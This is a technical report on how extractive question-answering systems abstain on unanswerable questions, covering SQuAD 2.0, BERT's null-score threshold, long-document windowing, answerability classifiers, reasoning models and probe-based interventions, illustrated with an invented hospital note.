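# Abstaining on unanswerable questions in extractive question answering, and how models compare with clinicians

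## What makes a question unanswerable, and the two ways to get it wrong

Extractive question answering is a natural language processing task in which a system answers a question by copying a span, or stretch of consecutive words, from a given text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension*, write the text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) t₁, t₂, …, tₙ and the answer as an unbroken run tᵢ, …, tᵢ₊ₖ within it. Because the system only copies, its answers are easy to score and trace to their source, but it cannot summarize or combine facts from different parts of the text.

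This definition assumes that the text contains the answer, but people who ask questions about a document usually can't be sure that it does. A question is unanswerable if the given text does not support an answer, even if one exists elsewhere. A system abstains when it returns "no answer" instead of a span. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, made abstaining part of a widely used benchmark with their dataset SQuAD 2.0. The practical problem since then has been how to build a system that abstains when it should, and how to know that it does.

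Medicine is the main applied case. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians at a growing number of hospitals can query a patient's record through a language model inside the record system. Unanswerable questions are common in medicine even when nobody writes them deliberately. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) used a test set for which physicians had written questions from the referral alone, before seeing the radiologist's report. Of the 614 questions, 154 had no answer in the report.

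### One note and three questions

Take an invented hospital note:

> 68-year-old woman with three days of fever and productive cough. Chest X-ray: right lower lobe pneumonia. White cell count 15.2 on arrival. Gave ceftriaxone. Stopped lisinopril because of low blood pressure. Continued metformin. Sister has type 2 diabetes. Went home on day 4.

The question "Why did the doctors stop lisinopril?" can be answered from the note, and the span to return is "low blood pressure". Clinical systems of this kind handle similar questions. *Adapting and evaluating a deep learning language model for clinical why-question answering* (Wen, Elwazir and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of why a patient's heart stress test was rescheduled, where the answer copied from the note is "hypotension".

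The question "Does she smoke?" is unanswerable from this note because nothing in it bears on smoking. The patient could answer it, but the system should abstain.

The question "What was her white cell count when she went home?" is a near miss, an unanswerable question whose text contains something that looks like the answer. The note gives a white cell count, a measure that tends to rise with infection, but it dates from her arrival. A system that looks for a number beside the words "white cell count" will find 15.2 and return it. Sinha and McDonald used a real near miss in their experiments. They asked about gallbladder stones in a patient who no longer had a gallbladder, but whose report described a stone in the bile duct.

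Near misses deserve the extra attention because their wrong answers are hard to spot. If a system answered the smoking question with "ceftriaxone", any reader would notice the mistake. Davis (2020) points out in *Unanswerable Questions About Images and Texts* that a program that crashes on bad input is a nuisance, but one that returns a plausible-looking result is much worse because the user gets no warning.

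Setting what the text supports against what the system does gives four outcomes.

| | System returns a span | System abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Text supports an answer | Answer (possibly the wrong span) | Over-abstention |
| Text does not support an answer | False answer | Correct abstention |

A false answer is a span returned for an unanswerable question, and the false-answer rate is the share of unanswerable questions that get one. Over-abstention means declining a question that the text answers, and its rate is the share of answerable questions that the system declines. A system can reduce its false-answer rate to zero by always abstaining, or its over-abstention rate to zero by always answering, so neither rate means much without the other.

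The top left cell of the table also includes cases where the system is right to answer but copies the wrong words. Asked why the doctors stopped lisinopril, a system might return "productive cough". Cough is a well-known side effect of lisinopril, so the two words often appear together in medical writing, but it is not the reason in this note. Sinha and McDonald therefore treat answering as two decisions: whether the report contains an answer and, if it does, which span gives it.

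### What each error costs a clinician

A false answer gives someone an unsupported statement that they may act on. A count of 15.2 on the day of discharge would suggest that the antibiotic had not cleared the infection, and a doctor who believed it might call the patient back or prescribe a second course. The answer is more believable because the figure is copied from the record. For the same reason, a system can show the figure in its original sentence, which lets the reader notice the words "on arrival".

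Busy readers may not notice an error. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on a tool used in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. Physicians who later reviewed 1,469 records found actively harmful recommendations from the model in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation. The tool gave advice instead of copying text, and a harmful recommendation in a record doesn't necessarily mean that a patient was harmed. Still, the figures are a reason not to rely on clinicians to catch errors.

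Over-abstention withholds answers that are in the record. At best, the clinician then has to read the whole record, which can be very long. The 68 Stanford patients whose notes Cahoon and colleagues used had a median of 400 notes each, and one had 9,319. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* cites analyses of patient safety reports in which difficulty reviewing documentation contributed to safety events. It is worse if the clinician takes "no answer" to mean that nobody wrote anything down. If the system declines to answer the lisinopril question, the next doctor may restart the drug without learning that the patient's blood pressure had fallen too low.

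Which error is more common depends heavily on the questions a tester asks. Cahoon and colleagues found that even the best model they tested missed about a quarter of the facts it should have reported, while 99.2% of the facts in a sample of responses were faithful to the record. They conclude that omission, not fabrication, is the dominant failure. But their benchmark consists of questions that the record does answer, so it cannot measure how often a model answers when it should abstain. Leaving facts out of a long answer is also a milder failing than declining to answer. In *M3*, a 2026 evaluation of a tool that turns questions into database queries, a fairly small open model abstained on only 69 of 100 unanswerable questions. It answered 15 from general knowledge. On another 12 it made the database equivalent of a near miss, running a valid query and then presenting the result as something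 it was not.

No single weighting of the two errors suits every use. Sinha and McDonald contrast a system that fills in form fields for someone to review later with one that answers a clinician's question about a specific patient, and argue that the two uses call for different weightings. A developer can apply such a weighting by setting the threshold at which the system abstains.

### The text, the expert and the model

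Three questions are easy to confuse here: whether the text contains the answer, whether an expert could supply it from outside knowledge, and whether a particular model would get it right. The invented note can pull them apart. Ask *why does she take metformin?*

The question can't be answered from the text, because the note lists metformin without giving a reason for it. A doctor could still answer "type 2 diabetes" almost at once and would very probably be right, since metformin is a standard treatment for it, although doctors sometimes prescribe the drug for other reasons. One model correctly abstains, while another copies "type 2 diabetes" from the sentence about the patient's sister. That answer is probably true of the patient, but it is still wrong because the sentence is about someone else.

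*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that depends only on the question and the text. A question has sufficient context if some plausible answer to it exists given the information in the text. The definition doesn't refer to a model or require anyone to know the true answer. The text can even be mistaken, so if the note gave the wrong reason for stopping lisinopril, the question would still be answerable from the note. However, a reader may not fill in connections that the text lacks. In one of the paper's examples, a statement that Bob's mother was born in New York does not settle where Bob was born, which is the same problem as in the example of the sister's diabetes.

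Because Joren and colleagues defined sufficiency separately from correctness, they could check how often the two differ. The stronger models of 2024 answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and many drew on facts the model had learned in training. In a few cases the context was probably mislabelled as insufficient, since the program that judged sufficiency agreed with human labels 93% of the time on a small test set. The models also gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient.

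Joren and colleagues conclude that a system should not abstain merely because the context is insufficient, since it would lose correct answers. That is reasonable advice for a general assistant, whose user wants the truth from any source, but bad advice for a system that reads patient records. A clinician who asks what the record contains will assume the answer is documented there, so a guess presented as documented misrepresents the record even if it is true of the patient.

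Whether a question is answerable also depends on which expert reads the text. Davis takes a sentence about Union forces meeting a Confederate army at the Battle of Olustee and asks which war the battle was part of. Many American readers could answer. Fewer of them could answer the same question about the Battle of White Mountain, though Czech readers might do better. Clinical questions also depend on the reader's knowledge. A cardiologist reviewed 100 questions labeled answerable that the Mayo Clinic system of Wen and colleagues had missed, and judged 8 of them unanswerable from the text alone. Either the note gave no reasoning that a reader without medical knowledge could follow, or it did not contain the right answer.

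One response is to rule out the expert's knowledge. Rajpurkar and colleagues in effect did this for SQuAD 2.0 when they asked writers for unanswerable questions that were impossible to answer from the paragraph alone. The rule is sound, but it leaves some cases unclear. Joren and colleagues hold that "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish the country, since there is a Paris in Texas, but that adding a sentence about Ali taking a train to Marseille does. To make that inference, a reader has to know that no train runs from Texas to France, which is also outside knowledge, though nearly everyone has it. A doctor may find the inference from metformin to diabetes just as obvious. Davis suspected that human judges would agree poorly on questions like these.

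A question that the text doesn't answer may still have an answer elsewhere. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests for abstention, separates questions that more context would make answerable from those that would stay open regardless. More context would settle whether the patient smokes, but not whether she will catch pneumonia again next winter. In clinical work, the missing fact often exists somewhere. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, had a language model sort the facts missing from machine-drafted notes of 3,000 primary care visits. About a third of those facts were only in the patient's existing record, and nearly another third were examination findings that nobody had spoken aloud. Abstaining on such a question can prompt a clinician to look elsewhere.

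### Confidence and calibration

Most systems give each output a confidence, a number that one can read as the probability that the output is right. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the system is right. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence. If about 90 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident, and if 98 are right, it is underconfident. The term applies only to a collection of answers, not to a single one.

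A more accurate model can be less well calibrated. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 1,664 questions about breast cancer patients, with "Unknown" as the correct label where the record held no conclusive information. In the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B was right 95.7% of the time but tended to be underconfident, and its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average. Llama-3.3-70B was right 95.0% of the time, with an average gap of only 3.9 points.

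That matters when someone uses confidence to decide when the system should abstain. The system answers if its confidence is above a set threshold and abstains if it is below. With a threshold of 90%, an underconfident system will decline many questions it would have answered correctly, while an overconfident one will give answers that should have been checked. An oncologist who reviewed Llama-3.1-70B's free-text answers on the Finnish records found clinically significant errors in 48 of the 1,664.

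A well-calibrated system is useful for abstaining only if its confidence is also higher for questions the text answers than for those it doesn't. About three-quarters of the questions in Sinha and McDonald's test set are answerable, so a system that gave every question a 75% chance of being answerable would be almost perfectly calibrated on that set but would not help in choosing which questions to decline.

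The model's confidence also has to reflect whether the text supports the answer. A model could be 95% confident that a patient takes metformin for type 2 diabetes, and be well calibrated about diagnoses, even though the note supports no answer. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) separate answerability from confidence in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models. They define answerability as a function a(x) of the input alone, which here means the question and its text, and confidence as a function c(x, y) of the input and the model's proposed answer y. They warn that answerability is hard to capture through confidence, so a system that abstains only when c(x, y) is low can still answer the metformin question.

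## Training a model to abstain

A model trained only on answerable questions learns to pick the span that best fits the question, because every training example contains a correct span. It never has to check that the text supports the span it picks. Rajpurkar and colleagues thought this was one reason why high-scoring systems were so easy to fool, and built SQuAD 2.0 to make the check necessary.

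### The questions in SQuAD 2.0

The first version of SQuAD, from 2016, pairs Wikipedia paragraphs with questions that the paragraphs answer. For version 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers $10.50 an hour to write 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs. Workers saw a whole article and had about seven minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type, such as the name of a company if the question asked which company started in 1992. Without these requirements, a model could identify unanswerable questions by their vocabulary, or by the lack of any answer of the right type, without reading the paragraph closely.

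These questions are designed to look answerable. When computer systems or people gave a wrong answer to an unanswerable question, about half the time it was exactly the plausible answer that the worker had marked.

Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 of the unanswerable questions by what makes them unanswerable. The table gives the percentage in each category, with examples invented for this report, based on the hospital note about the woman with pneumonia.

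| Why the question is unanswerable | Share | Example for the hospital note | Plausible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | 9% | Why did the doctors not stop lisinopril? | low blood pressure |
| Antonym | 20% | Why did the doctors start lisinopril? | low blood pressure |
| Swapped name, number or date | 21% | Why did the doctors stop metformin? | low blood pressure |
| Phrase that excludes what the text reports | 15% | What did the X-ray show in both lungs? | right lower lobe pneumonia |
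| Condition that nothing in the text meets | 4% | Which drug did she get on day 6 of her stay? | ceftriaxone |
| Other questions the text leaves open | 24% | How long has she taken metformin? | three days |
| None: the text does answer it | 7% | | |

Davis reads all of these categories except the mislabeled 7% as questions with a false premise. That fits the first five rows but not the 24%. One question in that group asks who discovered the plague bacterium, which has a real answer that the paragraph doesn't give. The difference matters in medicine because a doctor who asks a question before opening the record will often ask about something the record never mentions. Most of the unanswerable questions used to train a model on SQuAD 2.0 are of the other kind, since 69 of the 100 sampled conflict with something the paragraph does say.

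The share of unanswerable questions also differs between the parts of the dataset. It is one third in the training set (43,498 of 130,319) and about half in both the development set, which researchers use for tuning, and the test set, which they use for the final score. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that tuning the threshold on the development set worked slightly better than taking each model's most likely output, and suspected that this mismatch was the reason. The same problem is likely when a model is moved to a new setting, since the share of unanswerable questions will change again.

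### Scores from 2018 to now

SQuAD 2.0 uses an F1 score, which gives partial credit for a span that overlaps the right one. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A system that always abstains therefore gets 48.9 on the test set, the percentage of test questions that are unanswerable. The best of the three systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried in 2018 got 66.3. People got 89.5, although that figure overstates how well an individual does because it comes from a majority vote among nearly five crowdworkers per question on average. The best system had scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD, and it also did much better on automatically generated unanswerable questions.

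The gap between models and people closed quickly. BERT, a language model that Google released in October 2018, reached 83.1. Three months later, *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions* (Alberti, Lee and Collins, 2019) reported that the best system was 2.5 points from human performance and that the top 17 systems were all based on BERT. *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering* (Fajcik, Jon and Smrz, 2020) reported an average of 90.0 over ten training runs of ALBERT, a successor to BERT, on the development set, where people score 89.0.

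SQuAD 2.0 is no longer useful as a competition between systems. Around 7% of its unanswerable questions are mislabeled, so a system that scores well above people is partly reproducing the labelers' mistakes. The dataset is still useful as training data and as one component of larger tests. Its scores never measured how a system handles texts other than Wikipedia paragraphs, or questions from people who wanted to know the answer.

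### How BERT abstains

*BERT* (2018), by Jacob Devlin and three colleagues, describes a method of abstaining that needs almost no extra components. The network first learns general English by guessing hidden words in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further on examples of one task, in this case questions paired with texts.

The input is a single sequence made up of a special first token that stands for no word, the question, a separator, and the text. For each token, the network produces a vector, a list of numbers that depends on every other token in the sequence. Tᵢ is the vector for token *i*, and C is the vector for the special first token. Fine-tuning adds only two more vectors, S for "start" and E for "end".

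1. Each token gets a start score, S·Tᵢ, and an end score, E·Tᵢ. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.
2. A span from token *i* to token *j* scores S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ. The system finds the highest-scoring span in which the end does not come before the start.
3. The special first token gets a start and an end score in the same way. Their sum, S·C + E·C, is the null score, the score for "no answer".
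4. The system returns the best span only if its score is greater than the null score plus a margin, τ. Otherwise it abstains.

Training has to make these scores mean something. The network turns the start scores into probabilities with the formula

P_start(i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σₖ exp(S·Tₖ)

and does the same with the end scores. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −log P_start(i\*) − log P_end(j\*), where i\* and j\* are the correct start and end. For an unanswerable question, both are the special first token. "No answer" is thus one more place for the model to point, and it competes with the words of the text for probability.

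The question about the woman's white cell count when she went home can't be answered from the note. Suppose that partway through training, the special first token has a start score of 3.1 and an end score of 2.9, "15.2" has 3.6 and 3.2, and all the other tokens together add 10 to the sum in each formula. The special token's start probability is then 22.2 / (22.2 + 36.6 + 10), or 0.32, and its end probability is 0.34. The loss is about 2.2. It would be zero if both probabilities were 1, so the next training step adjusts the network to raise the special token's scores relative to those of "15.2".

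### Moving the margin

If training stopped there, the null score for this question would be 3.1 + 2.9 = 6.0 and the score for "15.2" would be 3.6 + 3.2 = 6.8. The table adds invented scores for three other questions about the note and shows the decision at three margin settings.

| Question | Best span | Span score | Null score | Difference | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
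| Why did the doctors stop lisinopril? | low blood pressure | 7.7 | 5.2 | 2.5 | answers | answers | abstains |
| What was her white cell count when she went home? | 15.2 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0.8 | answers | abstains | abstains |
| Why does she take metformin? | type 2 diabetes | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 | answers | answers | answers |
| Does she smoke? | productive cough | 2.1 | 8.6 | −6.5 | abstains | abstains | abstains |

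With no margin, the system gives a false answer about the white cell count. At τ = 1, the span would need a score above 7.0, so the system abstains, although the network is unchanged. It still gives the false answer about metformin. The metformin span beats its null score by more than the lisinopril span does, so any margin large enough to remove the false answer also removes the correct answer about lisinopril. No value of τ therefore gets all four questions right. The margin only sets a cutoff in the ranking of spans by how far they beat their null scores, and changing that ranking requires better training of the model.

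Devlin and colleagues chose the threshold τ that gave the highest F1 on the development set, a criterion that does not account for how serious each error would be in use.

The threshold in the code that Google (2018) released with BERT has the opposite sign from τ. The program abstains when the null score minus the span score exceeds the threshold, so raising the threshold makes it answer more often, whereas raising τ makes it answer less often.

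*BERT-large finetuned on squad v2*, a model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports an F1 of 81.6 on the development set. The F1 on unanswerable questions is 83.5, which means the model gave false answers to 16.5% of them. On answerable questions it is 79.6, but both over-abstention and badly chosen spans lower that score, so the over-abstention rate can't be worked out from it.

Because the method scores starts and ends separately, it can join the start of one candidate answer to the end of another. In an example from Fajcik and colleagues, BERT was asked about the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and its top answer ran from "little boy" through two sentences to "fat man", the name of the Nagasaki bomb. They tried scoring each start and end as a pair, while keeping the separate scores as an extra training target. This gave more exact matches on five of their six datasets. With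 BERT, the exception was SQuAD 2.0, where exact matches fell from 73.9% to 73.5%. Building better spans doesn't seem to help much with deciding when to abstain.

### Texts too long to read at once

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and a hospital record can contain hundreds of notes, so the text is usually split into overlapping windows that the model reads separately. Google's code uses windows of 384 tokens, including the question, and starts a new one every 128 tokens. The windows overlap because an answer near the edge of one might be cut off from the words that explain it.

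With an 11-token question and three special tokens, each window has room for 370 tokens of text, so the program splits a 1,000-token note into six overlapping windows. An answer near the 700th token falls inside three of them. In training, the program labels the other three "no answer", with the special first token as both the start and end of the answer, even though the question is answerable. A comment in the code describes discarding such windows, but the program keeps them. *BERTVision* (2022) uses the same labels.

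The labels are correct only if the answer appears once. Clinicians often copy text from one note to the next, so a window without the marked answer could easily contain another copy of it. Training on that window would teach the model to abstain even when the text contains the correct answer.

Splitting pages into windows also changes the balance of the training data. Alberti and colleagues worked with Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs real Google searches with whole Wikipedia pages. Each page gave about 30 windows, and 51% of the pages had no answer, so about 98% of all windows had none. A model trained on that mixture could do well by nearly always selecting the special first token, so Alberti and colleagues kept only one in 50 of the windows without answers, which left roughly equal numbers of windows with and without answers.

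How many empty windows to keep is a judgment call, and it affects how readily the model abstains. *Frustratingly Easy Natural Question Answering* (2019) reports that its early models were overconfident on unanswerable questions, and so it samples empty windows at different rates for answerable and unanswerable questions.

At prediction time, every window produces a best span and a null score, and the system has to combine them into one decision. Google's code compares the best span from any window with the lowest null score from any window. Using the lowest score is reasonable because, if only one window out of six contains the answer, the other five should have high null scores, which don't show whether the sixth contains it. Averaging them in would make the system abstain too often.

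The best span and the lowest null score can come from different windows, whose scores may not be on the same scale. Adding a constant to every start score in a window leaves the probabilities in the formula above unchanged, so training does nothing to keep the scale fixed. Suppose one window has a best span score of 7.5 and a null score of 7.9, and another has 2.6 and 3.0. In both windows, "no answer" scores 0.4 higher than the best span, but Google's rule compares 7.5 with 3.0 and returns the span.

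Alberti and colleagues avoid this by subtracting each window's null score from the scores of the spans in that window before comparing windows. Both windows in the example then score −0.4, so with a threshold of zero the system abstains. *Multi-passage BERT* (2019) provides some evidence that scale is a real problem. A model that scored passages separately got significantly worse as the number of passages grew, unless it also scored each passage's relevance. The experiment tested the choice of answer rather than the decision to abstain, but both depend on comparing the same scores.

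Neither rule removes the effect of length. Each extra window is another chance for some span to score well by accident, so with a fixed margin, false answers to unanswerable questions become more likely as the record grows. A margin tuned on single paragraphs is therefore probably too low for a full patient record.

### A separate classifier for answerability

The null-score method uses the same scores to find the answer span and to decide whether one exists. The alternative is to use a separate classifier for the second decision. *Stochastic Answer Networks for SQuAD 2.0* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system, built shortly before BERT appeared. The network's lower layers process the question and the paragraph. Their output goes to a span detector and a small classifier that outputs Pᵘ, the probability that the question is unanswerable.

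The two parts train together on a combined loss:

L = L_span + λ · L_classifier

L_span is the same kind of loss as BERT's. L_classifier penalizes the classifier for giving a low probability to the correct verdict, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The span detector can also abstain by pointing to a dummy word that Liu and colleagues added to the end of each paragraph.

| System | F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set |
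|---|---|
| Span detector alone | 70.7 |
| Trained jointly, classifier's verdict ignored | 72.2 |
| Trained jointly, abstains when Pᵘ is above 0.5 | 72.7 |

Most of the gain came from training the span detector and the classifier together, even without using the classifier's output. Learning to judge answerability seems to have improved the layers they share. Using the classifier's output as well added half a point, which could be chance. Liu and colleagues noticed that when the span detector pointed to the dummy word, the classifier usually agreed, so its output added little.

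The classifier was also not very good, with 75.3% accuracy on a set where random guessing would be right half the time. Raising λ to 1.5 increased accuracy to 76.8% but improved F1 by only 0.2. Still, the design has the advantage of scoring answerability separately from confidence in any particular span, so a developer can inspect and adjust each one. Alberti and colleagues gave their BERT system a similar extra output, with "no answer" as one of five answer types, though they used it only in training.

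### Instructing a general language model

Many systems now use a general language model, which writes its answer word by word and has no special token to point to. The developer tells it in the prompt to copy its answer from the text and says what to do if there isn't one. One common arrangement asks for an answerability flag beside the span. For the questions about lisinopril and smoking, the output might be:

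```
{"answerable": true,  "span": "low blood pressure"}
{"answerable": false, "span": null}
```

A simple program can read the flag and check that the span occurs word for word in the note. This check catches invented wording but not wrong answers copied from the note, such as "15.2". The flag also has no threshold to adjust, so a developer who wants to accept more unnecessary abstentions in exchange for fewer wrong answers, or the reverse, first has to get a numerical score from the model.

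*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and three colleagues at Meta, tested a system prompt that told models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to question a false assumption instead of answering. The prompt made models abstain on unanswerable questions more often without causing many more needless refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt fixes the underlying problem, which they think is poor reasoning about uncertainty.

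The benchmark covers 20 models and 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Because a model can decline to answer in many ways, another language model classifies each response as abstaining or not. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. One minus recall is roughly the false-answer rate.

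No model did well on every dataset, and the best average recall was 0.71. Size made almost no difference. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had recalls of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.68. One of the worst results, a recall of almost zero, was on MediQ, a medical dataset from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed all the information about the patient. MediQ is multiple-choice, which may have led models to pick an option instead of abstaining.

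### Reasoning models

Kirichenko and colleagues expected that reasoning might help. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. This should give it more chances to notice that something is missing. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that other developers had built them from.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
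|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| The same model trained to reason (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| The same model trained to reason (s1.1) | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Accuracy rose by 3 and 5 points, while recall fell by 20 and 28. Recall also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects the reasoning training had concentrated on. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, it solved more problems but did not abstain more often on the unanswerable ones, and on one dataset it abstained less often. The written working often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer.

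The drop was measured in only two pairs of models, and its cause is unclear. One possibility is reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for answers a program can verify, since the model may never be rewarded for saying "I don't know". Kirichenko and colleagues examined this stage separately in Tülu, a family of models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning lowered average recall from 0.67 to 0.66 in the larger model and from 0.53 to 0.51 in the smaller one, much less than the 20-point drop. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, had a recall of 0.66, close to the 0.69 of the ordinary GPT-4o.

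More relevant to extractive question answering is how Tülu's early training stages, in which the model learns to follow instructions, affected abstention. They improved it on most kinds of unanswerable question but worsened it on questions whose context lacks a needed detail, which clinical systems encounter all the time. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the published training data contain few such questions. If so, the remedy is to train on unanswerable questions, which worked for BERT.

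All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The figures don't show how a current model would do on the same questions, but they are a good reason to test a reasoning model for abstention before using it on patient records.

### When the signal is there but the model answers anyway

A model could fail to abstain because it has no internal signal that the question is unanswerable, or because it has one that its output doesn't reflect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for evidence of the second explanation. They gave five reasoning models 1,000 mathematics problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a key fact. The prompt told the models to make no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

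The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they made up the missing fact and used it to solve the problem, as when one invented a $9.99 handling charge. At other times they repeated themselves until they reached the 10,000-token limit, often after writing that the problem might lack information.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. More than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens produced "I don't know" at some interruption. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since each attempt was interrupted many times and one "I don't know" was enough to count. At each interruption they also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and most of the explanations were correct. But that question reveals that the problem is unanswerable, so a correct explanation shows only that the model can find the flaw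 once it knows there is one.

Testing the models' internal activity avoids both problems. Liu and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a problem is solvable from the numbers inside the network. The arithmetic is almost the same as for BERT's null score, since both use a dot product between a learned vector and a vector from inside the network. The probes were trained on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. Their accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and for most of the models it passed 80% by the end, where guessing would give 50%. The probes might be detecting traces of how the problems were edited instead of their unsolvability, though that would make the rise in accuracy harder to explain.

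The most practical evidence comes from using the signal during reasoning. After each reasoning step, the probe estimated the probability that the problem was unsolvable. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system inserted a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop and write "I don't know" if it was. The system could also end the reasoning early. The table gives the results on a separate set of 284 unsolvable and 284 solvable problems.

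| Model | Abstains on unsolvable problems | With the probe and warning | Accuracy on solvable problems | With the probe and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

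Much of the increase in abstention came from the wording of the warning. When Liu and colleagues removed it and only cut the reasoning short, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 26.1% of the unsolvable problems instead of 60.9%, and it made up missing facts more often than it had with no intervention. A model that has to stop early tends to guess unless it is reminded that it may decline to answer.

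The study used mathematics problems and fairly small models, so the percentages won't carry over to clinical notes. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 points, but the study did not report how much of that fall came from over-abstention.

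## Making unanswerable questions for training and testing

Developers need unanswerable questions to train a model to abstain and to test whether it does. Few datasets include any, because their builders mostly collect questions that the text answers. Developers can pair a question with a different passage, edit the question by rule, pay people to write questions that the passage seems to answer but doesn't, or collect questions from people who have not seen the text. An example that a program creates and labels, without a person checking whether the text answers the question, is called a heuristic negative.

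### Pairing a question with another passage

The easiest method is to keep the question and replace the text. For example, a program takes "Why did the doctors stop lisinopril?" from the note about the woman with pneumonia, pairs it with another patient's note, and labels the pair unanswerable.

If the program picks the other note at random, it will probably not mention lisinopril, and a model can reject the pair without reading closely. The usual remedy is to pick a passage that shares words with the question. TF-IDF, a standard score, counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, so "lisinopril" counts for much more than "doctors". In 2017 Clark and Gardner used TF-IDF to pair SQuAD questions with other paragraphs from the same Wikipedia article. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that these paragraphs often had little to do with the question, because one article has few paragraphs to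 choose from.

A closer match brings the opposite risk, that the new passage answers the question. If another patient also stopped lisinopril, that patient's note may well give a reason, which would make the "unanswerable" label wrong. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) swaps in a similar paragraph from the same article. Annotators had not marked that paragraph as the answer, but it can still contain the answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026), which uses a criminal law handbook, guards against this by removing the supporting passage and every other passage in the same numbered section before choosing ten replacements.

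Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *AGent*, built a pipeline that tries to control both risks.

1. For each SQuAD question, TF-IDF finds the ten best-matching paragraphs in the whole dataset, leaving out the original. This produced 975,520 pairs. In a hand-checked sample of 100, one was answerable.
2. Six models, trained on answerable questions and a random sample of the pairs, attempt the remaining pairs. The pipeline keeps a pair only if at least two models answer it, which left 89,432.
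3. A formula based on the models' confidence removes pairs that are probably answerable. Tran and colleagues labeled 200 pairs by hand and set the cutoff so that none of the answerable ones got through. That left 50,404.

The last step is necessary because selecting for difficulty also selects for wrong labels, since models are especially likely to answer a pair that contains an answer. If 1% of the original pairs were answerable and nearly all of them survived the second step, they would make up about 11% of the remaining pairs. Even after the last step, three experts who reviewed 100 of the final pairs judged 6% to be answerable.

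### Editing the question or the passage

A program can also keep the text and change the question. Jia and Liang wrote rules in 2017 that swap names and numbers for similar ones, and nouns and adjectives for antonyms. These rules could turn "Why did the doctors stop lisinopril?" into "Why did the doctors stop metformin?" This takes as little work as swapping passages. The text still contains the answer to the original question, so the new question usually has a plausible wrong answer.

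Rule-based edits typically produce questions with little variety, because the rules make only a few kinds of change. An edit can also leave the question answerable. If a rule changes "lisinopril" to "metformin" in "What did the doctors do about lisinopril?", the new question can also be answered from the note, because the doctors continued metformin.

Another option is to edit the passage. Deleting "because of low blood pressure" from the note makes the lisinopril question unanswerable and leaves almost everything else the same. *RefusalBench* (2025) uses a language model to make edits like this, one type of change at a time and at a set intensity. The "unanswerable" label will be wrong if the record gives the same reason elsewhere.

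### Paying people to write near misses

People can write unanswerable questions that no simple rule would produce, but hiring them costs more. The wages for SQuAD 2.0 come to at least 25 cents per unanswerable question, or about $13,000 in all. Clinical questions would cost far more because the writers need medical training.

People also make mistakes. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 7% of the questions in their sample were mislabeled, about the same error rate as in the final AGent pairs.

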